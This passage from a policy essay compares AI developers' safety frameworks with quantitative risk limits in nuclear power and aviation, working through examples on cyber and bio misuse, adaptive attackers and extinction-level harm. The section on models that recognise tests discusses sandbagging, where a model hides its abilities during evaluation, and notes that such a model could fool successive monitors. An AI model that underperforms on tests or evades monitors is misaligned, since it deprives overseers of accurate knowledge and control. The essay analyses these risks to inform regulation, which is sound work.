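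Cybercrime is also the easiest danger to estimate, because attacks happen every day. For biological weapons, researchers have had to start from hypothetical test results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion to the cyber study, describes work by Righetti and by Halstead and Righetti. For instance, they supposed that AI let an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and estimated how much this would raise the chance that a lone terrorist starts an epidemic.

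Another approach is to ask for less precision. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, give assessors a workbook for listing hazards and tracing how each could lead to harm. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* summarises their formula, the chance of a harmful scenario is

chance that the ability exists × chance that somebody misuses it × chance that the misuse causes harm.

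Multiplying invented figures of 50%, 2% and 1% gives 1 in 10,000. Assessors place each likelihood in a broad band and combine it with the severity of the harm to choose one of ten risk levels. They would only have to decide whether a chance was closer to 1 in 1,000 or to 1 in 10,000, which is more reasonable to ask of them. But a range as wide as the one for ransomware would still cover at least three tenfold bands.

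*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which link the estimates so that new evidence about one step changes the estimates for the others. It also points out that there are still no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable, and better risk models cannot supply them.

### The missing accident record

Koessler and colleagues think the main objection to applying engineering methods to AI models is that nobody can yet estimate the risks from AI reliably. There have been few accidents to learn from. The information that does exist is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists.

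A long period without a successful attack is only weak evidence that the risk is very low. Suppose a certain kind of attack has not succeeded in 30 years. By the arithmetic that Butler and Finelli applied to software, this shows with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance of success was below about 10% (3 ÷ 30), which is a thousand times the limit in the worked example.

Engineers also set limits they could not verify directly. No manufacturer can fly a new airliner for billions of hours before passengers board it, and no reactor has run for close to the 100,000 years needed to test Britain's limit on accidents with 100 deaths. Engineers instead test the parts and use the results to calculate the risk for the whole system. AI developers could do some of this too. Red teams can estimate how many attackers get past the safeguards, trials with novices can show how much a model helps with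 some steps, and intelligence agencies may have a rough idea of how many groups are trying.

A limit on risk can be useful even if nobody can directly observe whether a company meets it, because the risk can be estimated, as it is for nuclear reactors. Estimates for AI might not be as good, since reactor parts have known failure rates. A regulator could set numerical limits where developers can measure the parts, as with jailbreaks, and require good practice elsewhere, as aviation regulators do for software.

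Koessler and colleagues also recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. The break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026 provide some of this data, and Anthropic reported how many transcripts it had searched, so outsiders can roughly estimate how often such incidents occur. A few incidents like these are weak evidence of how likely catastrophes are, but reactor engineers also rely on records of minor failures.

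### Attackers who adapt

An attack, unlike a pump failure, can be deliberately timed for when a backup is out of order. Attackers look for weak points, share the ones they find and change their methods when defenders catch up. Murray and colleagues give the example of the ransomware gang Cl0p, which used to both steal and encrypt its victims' data and now increasingly only steals it. They had to leave defenders' reactions out of their own models, and they expect any model of cybercrime to need constant revision.

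In the worked example, people could also respond to the model simply by trying more often. Say that news of it tempts another 50 groups to attempt an attack. Even if none of them gets any help from it, they add

50 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00005,

which uses up half of the allowance. All 150 groups must now fit into the other half, and the share that may get past the safeguards drops from 11% to 3.7%. A developer that had tested its safeguards against the old figure would be over the limit, although neither the model nor the safeguards had changed.

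A risk estimate for an AI model goes out of date much faster than one for a reactor, so a developer would have to repeat it every few months and keep a safety margin. Anthropic could do this in its regular Risk Reports.

Engineering also has a precedent for dealing with deliberate attacks. Nuclear regulators specify how strong an attack a power station's operator must be able to defeat, including how the attackers are armed and whether they have inside help, and then test the guards against it. They don't rely on estimating how likely terrorists are to attack. An AI regulator could similarly require safeguards to withstand attacks by a skilled team for a set number of hours. This avoids guessing how many attackers there will be, but somebody still has to decide how strong the team should be.

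### Harm without an upper bound

A bridge collapse kills at most the people on or near the bridge, but leading AI developers say their technology could, in the worst case, lead to human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, points out that if there were even a negligible chance of extinction, its severity in an ordinary risk assessment would appear to be infinite. Multiplying infinite severity by any probability above zero gives an infinite risk. No safeguard could then make the risk acceptable, and the calculation would give the same result for a careful developer as for a reckless one.

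Treating the harm as finite doesn't help much. Britain's nuclear regulator accepts at most a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people. If an accident with twice the deaths may happen half as often, the limit for an accident that kills all 8 billion people is

1/100,000 × 100/8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 8 trillion a year.

Nobody could show that any technology meets this standard. Some people will conclude that nobody should build the most powerful AI, and others that the method is useless for such dangers.

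A regulator can set a separate maximum probability for each level of harm, which avoids having to multiply probability by harm. It could decide, for example, that the yearly chance of extinction may not exceed one in a million, without claiming to derive that limit from a monetary value for human life. This would be a political choice, as the limit for Canvey Island was.

Another option is to set *red lines*, which rule out a harm altogether instead of weighing it against benefits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes them as an emerging idea that draws on arms control, humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints. They suit harms that most people would not accept in exchange for any benefit. But a developer would still have to show that its model will not cross the line, and since it can't be certain, it would need something like a limit on the acceptable probability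 of crossing it.

### Models that recognise tests

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that developers write as if they knew much more than they do. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, though the series gives its authors' own views. The three writers reviewed five safety frameworks published up to March 2025 and inserted the words they thought were missing. For example, where Google DeepMind wrote of safeguards for models "reaching" a critical level, they added "assessed as" before "reaching". They found that the frameworks made little or no allowance for the possibility that a model reaches such a level without anyone noticing.

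According to Collman and colleagues, the companies list the dangers they can foresee and guard against those, but never estimate the total risk, which includes the dangers they have missed. Anthropic left persuasion out of its framework's commitments because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding of a danger is not evidence that the danger is small. They want each developer to estimate separately the chances that it has failed to anticipate a dangerous ability, that it has failed to detect one, and that it cannot contain one, as well as the risk that remains after all its safeguards.

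A particular worry is that a capable model may deliberately do badly on a test, a behaviour known as *sandbagging*, whereas a bridge cannot try to influence the result of its inspection. OpenAI's doubts about catching such behaviour in Astra support this worry.

A developer can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose that tests show a tenfold increase in attackers' chance of success, but there is a 10% chance that the model hid its ability and the true increase is a hundredfold. The added risk is then

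(0.9 × 0.0009 + 0.1 × 0.0099) × r = 0.0018 × r,

and the permitted share of groups that get past the safeguards falls from 11% to 5.6%. A one-in-ten chance of being fooled thus halves the allowance. To estimate that chance, a developer could train some models to hide an ability and count how often its own testers found it.

Estimating risk this way works tolerably well when the danger is a human attacker. If the danger is the model itself, there are no groups of attackers to count and no past rate to start from. The safeguards may also fail together, because a model that can fool one monitor can probably fool the next. A risk estimate for loss of control would be little more than somebody's opinion, and the critics of engineering methods are largely right about this.

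Collman and colleagues hold that sound engineering requires developers to put a number on their uncertainty, "even if that number is itself a guess", and to revise it as they learn more. They suspect that companies avoid such numbers because honest ones would show that they ought to stop. They believe that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, but their argument about numbers does not depend on that belief. Part of their criticism is now out of date, since Anthropic has begun to publish overall verdicts and a few ranges. Their complaint that no company states how much residual risk it accepts still holds for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as of December 2026.

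### Precise answers from rough guesses

The 11% in the worked example looks exact, but it depends on guesses. Suppose that the number of groups could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000, that each group's own chance of success could be anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, and that the model could multiply that chance by anything from 2 to 100. With the most favourable figures, the added risk is at most

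10 × (2 − 1) ÷ 10,000,000 = 1 in a million,

and the model needs no safeguards at all. With the least favourable figures, it is 0.99 × r, and only about one group in 10,000 may get past. A company that wants to release its model can probably find a defensible set of inputs that allows it to.

Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that numbers can give those estimates a "veneer of plausibility". They suggest asking separate experts about separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that none of them can steer the total. A government could go further and supply the inputs that a company has no special knowledge of, such as the number of groups, while outside testers checked the share that gets past the safeguards. The company would then control fewer of the numbers that determine whether it may release its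 model.

Murray and colleagues argue that even imprecise numbers are useful because they let experts see exactly where they disagree. Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage from cybercrime and the damage stays level, someone will have to explain the discrepancy.

When the possible values differ by a factor of 100 or more, the average depends mostly on the worst cases, so a developer that uses only its most likely estimate will understate the expected harm, sometimes severely. It would do better to calculate the permitted share for pessimistic inputs as well, and to explain why it rejects those inputs if it releases the model anyway.

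Murray and colleagues found that the four factors in their models contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so no single study would narrow the ranges much. For the next few years, risk models are likely to be more useful for choosing safeguards and tests than for deciding whether to release an AI model whose estimated risk is near the limit. They could still help in clearer cases. If even favourable inputs put the estimated risk far over the limit, the developer doesn't need precise figures to know that it should delay the release.

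### AI practice beside engineering practice

Developers could adopt much of engineering practice without settling any of these arguments. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), an Oxford-led study, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. In those standards, criteria for acceptable risk refer to an event's likelihood and consequences. The study found that the companies' thresholds were connected to risk "only implicitly". The companies rarely explained how a test result translates into a likelihood or severity of harm, or how they combine the results of several tests. It was also unclear whether thresholds in different fields represented similar levels of risk. OpenAI's "High" in biology may allow far more expected harm than its "High" in cybersecurity, or far less.

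The comparison favored the companies in some respects. The standards tend to be abstract, and committees revise them only every few years. Under the standards, a manufacturer should start from the intended use of its product, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies' frameworks include useful practices that general standards lack, such as stress tests by outsiders and quick tests that trigger more thorough ones. They recommend combining the frameworks with the standards.

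These proposals come from a fairly small group of people. Researchers from SaferAI wrote the framework with paired scores, the cyber models and the audit of company policies, and several of them also worked on the Oxford-led comparison. Agreement among these four works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be. None of the proposals has yet determined whether a frontier model was released.

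The last column of the table combines the proposals of Koessler and colleagues with those of Campos and colleagues.

| | AI developers, December 2026 | British nuclear power | Civil aviation | Proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of risk | Mostly what a model can do, such as help a novice make a known pathogen | Deaths per year | Catastrophic failures per flight-hour | Added yearly chance of a stated harm |
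| Limit | Mostly words, such as "significantly help" or "sufficiently minimize" | 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public; 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident with 100 or more deaths | 1 in a billion for each failure condition | A number, with matching scores for the model and its safeguards |
| Evidence | Capability tests, red-teaming and expert judgement | A safety case that combines known failure rates | Failure rates for hardware; a prescribed process for software | A risk model with ranges, based on tests and expert estimates |
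| Authority | The developer; in the EU, the Commission can object | The regulator, under an act of Parliament | The regulator | A regulator; until one acts, the developer after public consultation |
| Consequence of failing | More safeguards, a narrower release or a delay, though the developer can also rewrite the threshold | The regulator can refuse a new plant; an old one may keep running if its operator has a plan to reduce the risk | The design gets no certificate | Koessler and colleagues: the company tells its board or regulator, or runs more tests. Campos and colleagues: development stops until the safeguards are good enough |
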